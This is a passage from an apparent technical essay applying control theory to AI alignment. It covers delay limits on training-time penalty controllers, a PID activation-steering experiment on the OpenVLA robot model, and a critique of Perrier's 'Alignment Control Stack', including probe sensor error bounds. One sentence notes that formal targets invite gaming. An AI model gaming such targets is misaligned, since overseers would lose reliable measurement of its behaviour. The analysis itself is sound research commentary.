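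For a delay of m steps, this controller is stable only if the fraction k it corrects at each step satisfies

k < 2 sin(π / (4m + 2))

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.45 with three steps and about 0.016 with 100. So a program that adjusted a penalty at every step, using readings 100 steps old, would have to make very small corrections and would be slow to stop a fault that grows quickly.

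Training adds a delay even when the sensor is immediate, because a new penalty changes each weight update only a little and the behaviour changes as the updates add up. This delay may have made the controller overshoot and then settle in the hallucination run, where the rate of successful retractions fell by more than half after step 60 and then partly recovered. However, the evidence is only three measurements, and the controller was tracking the share of attempts that were retractions, whether or not they succeeded.

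A team can start several training runs from the same checkpoint and try a different correction strength in each. This is an advantage over most physical systems, such as chemical plants, which engineers can't return to exactly an earlier state.

### A literal feedback controller

The robot experiment in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* has much of what training lacks. The sensor immediately measures the height or speed of a simulated arm, and the target is a number, either twice the starting height or 30 centimetres per second. The weights of the model, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control network called OpenVLA, stay fixed.

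The actuator is a set of ten neurons associated with words for movement, such as "up" and "forward". A PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms, sets their activation α from the current error e:

α = 4e + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + 1 × (change in e)

If the arm starts at 0.8 metres, the target is 1.6 and the error is 0.8. The first term contributes 3.2 and the second 0.4, for a total of 3.6. If the arm doesn't move, the second term adds another 0.4 at the next step. The researchers cap α at 20 because stronger interventions made the robot fail more often. They trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task.

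The table averages their results over four sets of tasks.

| Steering | Tasks completed, height | Average height | Tasks completed, speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant, α = 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Feedback steering preserved the robot's performance, but the arm moved at almost the same height and speed as it did without steering, even though the researchers conclude that the steering was effective. Average speed includes pauses for grasping, so they also measured how far the speed exceeded a threshold during active movement. The PID controller made no difference to that measure either. It seems to have preserved performance mainly because it changed the robot's movement very little.

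The results were better on a separate set of tasks, BridgeData V2. The PID controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second, and task completion rose from 40% to 45.8%. Constant steering reached 25.2 centimetres per second but completed only 14.9% of tasks. So feedback can improve the trade-off, although the arm still moved well under the target speed. Even at full strength, the ten neurons couldn't bring the arm near its targets, and an accurate sensor doesn't make up for this lack of controllability.

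### The case for formal control theory

Perrier argues that alignment research would benefit from control theory even where the mathematics fits imperfectly. Much of this research reports what happened to particular models, which makes results hard to compare or generalise. Control theory has methods for proving that a system will stay stable, finding which states it can reach, and limiting the damage from errors of a known size. Perrier also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, so that researchers can specify where each safeguard acts and whether it interferes with others.

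Perrier argues that networks are not too complex to control, because engineers already use approximate models to control uncertain, high-dimensional systems. He answers the objection that any formal target invites gaming by saying that this applies to every method based on optimisation. Both replies are reasonable, but the second does not solve the problem of gaming.

Perrier's worked example shows what is missing. Its controller chooses weight updates u to minimise a cost at each step:

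(w − w*)ᵀ Q (w − w*) + uᵀ R u

The first term penalises distance from the target weights w*, and the second penalises large updates. The matrices Q and R set the strength of each penalty. A developer who knew w* could load those weights and skip the training. The equations don't include the training data or the prediction loss, so the example leaves out learning.

The example also has an observability problem. Its sensor reads one fixed combination of the weights, and the weights change only through the controller's updates and random noise. Each new reading therefore measures the same combination, as with the two constant numbers earlier. Perrier adds a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings. With more than one weight and noise in every direction, the filter's uncertainty about the unmeasured combinations grows without limit, so the paper's steady-state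 solution doesn't exist. Engineers could avoid this by reading the weights directly, but they would still need the rule that connects weights to behaviour.

The most useful idea to borrow may be the habit of stating how wrong a sensor can be. Suppose the disturbance is 10 and the sensor's error is known to be at most 2 in either direction. The worst possible miss is then

(10 + 2K) / (1 + K)

which is 2.8 at K = 9 and 2.08 at K = 99. It never falls below 2, so a better guarantee requires a better sensor. A thermometer's manufacturer can supply such a limit after testing the instrument. For a probe on a model in training, researchers can measure the error on text they already have, but nobody yet knows how to bound it for the text and activations that the training will produce.
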